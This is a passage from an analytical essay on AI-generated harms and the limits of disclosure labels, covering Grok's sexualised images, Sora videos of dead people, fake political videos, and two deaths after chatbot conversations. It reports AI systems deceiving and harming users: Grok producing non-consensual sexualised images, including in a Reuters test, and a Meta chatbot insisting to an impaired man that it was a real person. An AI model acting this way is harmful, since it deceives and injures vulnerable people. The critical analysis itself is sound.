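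The counterfactual test is to ask what harm would remain if everyone knew the truth, and in these threads nearly everyone did. The harm was still considerable, as the women who described their distress in January made clear. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI that month. She alleges that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures of her after she told it that she did not consent. She and the other users would have learned nothing new from a label. A label might have helped if someone reposted a picture elsewhere without the thread, but that is a separate and probably smaller part of the injury.

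Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the group examined a sample of 20,000 posts out of 4.6 million, classed 65% of the images as sexualised and thought that 0.5% showed children. Scaling up from the sample gives the estimate of three million sexualised images, and an estimate of about 23,000 images showing children.

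The group did not check whether the people shown had consented, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves, so the figure of three million is not a count of victims. Consent makes no difference to sexualised images of children, but the figure of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by about a fifth in either direction even if the researchers classified every image correctly. An earlier sample, studied by the research group AI Forensics, had similar findings about who was affected. Computer Weekly reports that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

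X responded on 9 January by limiting image generation through Grok on X to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that this ban applied only where such images are illegal. By the next morning there were reports that Grok in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

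Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had already announced an investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The case was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, though it had reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law. A European investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

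Officials in both investigations are asking whether X assessed the risks and kept illegal content off its service, not whether viewers knew the pictures were fake. The questions they are asking are better suited to a harm with a low d.

### What refusal and removal have achieved

An AI system that refuses to make a picture prevents all the harm the picture would have done, whether or not viewers would have believed it was real. The benefit depends on how often the system refuses and how many users then use another tool instead.

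After X had announced its restrictions, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in a first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta all refused the same requests. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited the finding about consent in its report on new restrictions that Ofcom had disclosed. The Reuters test predates those restrictions, so its results do not show how Grok behaves now.

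The comparison shows that refusal is technically possible, since other companies' systems refused. Those systems are not necessarily safe against every user, however. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a *WIRED* report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to replace women's clothing with bikinis in images. About a hundred requests from reporters are also weak evidence of what millions of users ask for.

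Users may respond to a refusal or a ban by going elsewhere. In February 2018, Reddit closed the forum where sexual deepfakes had first spread, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to a website devoted to such videos, according to Ding and colleagues. Ding and Suresh report that the site had collected over a billion views by 2023. Reddit's ban did not end the practice, but it may still have reduced it, because nobody counted the users who lost interest instead of moving, or knows how large the forum would have become.

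The best test of whether platforms remove reported images predates the 48-hour deadline in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In 2024, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as intimate images shared without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

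Both groups contained the same kind of pictures, so the platform was evidently able to remove all of them quickly. It had a strong reason to act on the copyright notices, because ignoring a valid one risks liability under American law. No comparable federal duty existed for intimate images at the time. The new deadline creates one, so the result is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one platform and a small number of pictures.

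No one seems to have published measurements yet of how well platforms have met the deadline since it took effect in May 2026. Companies' own reports are of limited use. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the moderation decisions that platforms must submit to a public EU database, and found that Instagram had removed or demoted the content in 99.97% of its decisions about synthetic media. But the database lists only content that Instagram acted on, so it can't be used to measure how much Instagram missed, or how many people saw a picture before it was removed. In Britain, Ofcom warned companies in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes, so results may follow.

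### Sora videos of the dead

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025 with a control that let users decide whether others could put their likeness in videos. Dead people had no such protection, and within days users were making videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Malcolm X and other historical figures. Sora put a visible watermark on its clips, but services for removing it soon appeared online.

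Most of these videos could not have fooled anyone who knew who the person was. One reportedly showed Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. On 6 October, the actress Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014. She did not say which tool they came from. Bernice King replied that she felt the same about videos of her own father and also asked people to stop.

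Both women knew the videos were fake. They were hurt by seeing strangers use their fathers as puppets, and a larger watermark would not have changed that, so d is close to zero for this injury. A small part of the wider harm may depend on deception, since a pupil who finds a more serious clip of King without its watermark could mistake invented words for his. The daughters' distress is real whether or not the dead can themselves be wronged, which is a harder question. Kirkpatrick's argument about authority over one's own face might extend to the dead.

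On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King because of "disrespectful depictions". OpenAI said that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it not to use the person's likeness. This policy gives families a say in how a likeness is used, rather than only informing viewers. However, families have to make the request themselves, and "recently" excludes many people whose children or grandchildren are alive. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many requests it has received or how often users get around the blocks, so the policy's effect is unknown.

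Private families can suffer in the same way. In January 2026, Indicator reported on synthetic videos mocking Renée Good, whom a US immigration officer had shot dead in Minneapolis that month. When someone becomes known only through their death, the family has no estate managers to negotiate with a technology company.

### Openly fake political videos

On 29 September 2025, after a White House meeting about a looming government shutdown, President Donald Trump posted an AI-made video of Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries. It gave Jeffries a cartoonish sombrero and moustache, played mariachi music and had a fake Schumer insult his own party and its voters. Nobody could reasonably have taken it for a recording. Jeffries, who is Black, called it bigotry, while Vice President JD Vance said he found it funny.

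A compulsory label would have been pointless, because almost nothing about the video would have changed if every viewer had known it was fake. It is more debatable whether the video did harm or only gave offence. Jeffries is a powerful man who was able to answer back on television. The stronger case for harm concerns Mexican Americans, whom the video used as a joke about illegal immigration, but any effect on how others treat them would be hard to measure. American law protects political mockery of this kind, and no authority stepped in. The White House showed the video on screens in its briefing room.

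A more difficult case followed on 17 October, when the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, published an advertisement with a fabricated video of Schumer. In it, he grins and repeats "every day gets better for us" as the shutdown drags on. Small text in a corner disclosed that AI had generated the footage. Schumer had said those words to a reporter from the news outlet Punchbowl News, which printed them, but no camera had recorded him saying them with a grin. He had been explaining that his party had prepared well for an argument about health care.

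Viewers could falsely believe that the footage is real and that Schumer was gloating about a shutdown that left people without pay. The disclosure corrects the first belief for anyone who reads it. It does not correct the second, which viewers may hold more confidently once they learn that the quotation is genuine. Including the full sentence from the interview would have been a better remedy than a larger label. Some of the harm would vanish if viewers also knew the context, and less if they knew only that the footage was artificial. A bad impression might outlast both corrections, as with the fake video of Nancy Pelosi.

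The Senate committee defended its use of AI, and its communications director told critics to adapt. X left the advertisement up, although its rules prohibit deceptive synthetic media that is likely to cause harm. Nobody seems to have measured how the advertisement affected Schumer's reputation. In the New York University experiment, voters trusted candidates less when their attack advertisements carried an AI disclaimer, so the disclosure may have hurt the committee. But the committee was not on any ballot, so it was perhaps more willing to take that risk.

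### Two deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that it had designed its chatbots to seem like real people, that one of them had drawn her son into a romantic and sexual relationship, and that the service had failed to respond properly when he wrote about suicide. A notice above the chats reminded users that everything the characters said was made up.

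Accounts differ on whether Sewell understood that the chatbot was not a person. *The New York Times* reported that he did. His mother's complaint alleges that, like many children his age, he lacked the maturity to understand that it was not real. If the newspaper was right, the notice gave him no new information, and the alleged harm did not depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person, though it could still have depended on a belief that the character loved him. If the complaint was right, the harm did involve deception, and a line of text was not enough to correct it.

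In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, but in January 2026 the parties, who included Google, told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no court will decide the question. Character.AI had meanwhile stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Like a refusal to generate pictures, this measure does not depend on what the user believes, though the company must be able to tell who is under 18.

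The second death involved a false belief about the chatbot's identity. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot, on Facebook Messenger. In messages his family gave Reuters, the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. In March he packed a suitcase and hurried to catch a train in the dark. He fell, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

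He would probably not have set out if he had understood that no woman was waiting for him, so d was high. The chat opened with a warning that AI generated the messages, but Reuters observed that the chatbot's first few messages pushed the warning off the screen. A smaller "AI" mark remained under the chatbot's name, but the chatbot told him, in affectionate and personal language, that it was a real person. The notices therefore failed on noticing and belief, which are n and b in the formula for the harm that a label removes.

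A reminder every three hours, as New York now requires, would have repeated that the chatbot was an AI but would not have stopped it from claiming otherwise. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human would address the problem more directly. Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines did not forbid its chatbots from telling users that they were real. Meta declined to comment on the death.

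Both families believe that a chatbot led to their relative's death, but neither case can show what would have happened without one. Both men had other things going on in their lives, and the public knows about the conversations mainly through the relatives' lawyers and reporters. Two deaths also can't show how often such notices fail, because the successes rarely become public. A user who reads a notice, feels foolish and closes the app gives nobody a reason to sue or call a journalist.

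The image cases came to light in a similar way, because a famous person objected or a campaign group investigated. Even the estimate of three million Grok images counts images, not people harmed. The cases show that openly fake images can hurt someone and that a person can be harmed even with an accurate notice on the screen, but they don't show how common either is.
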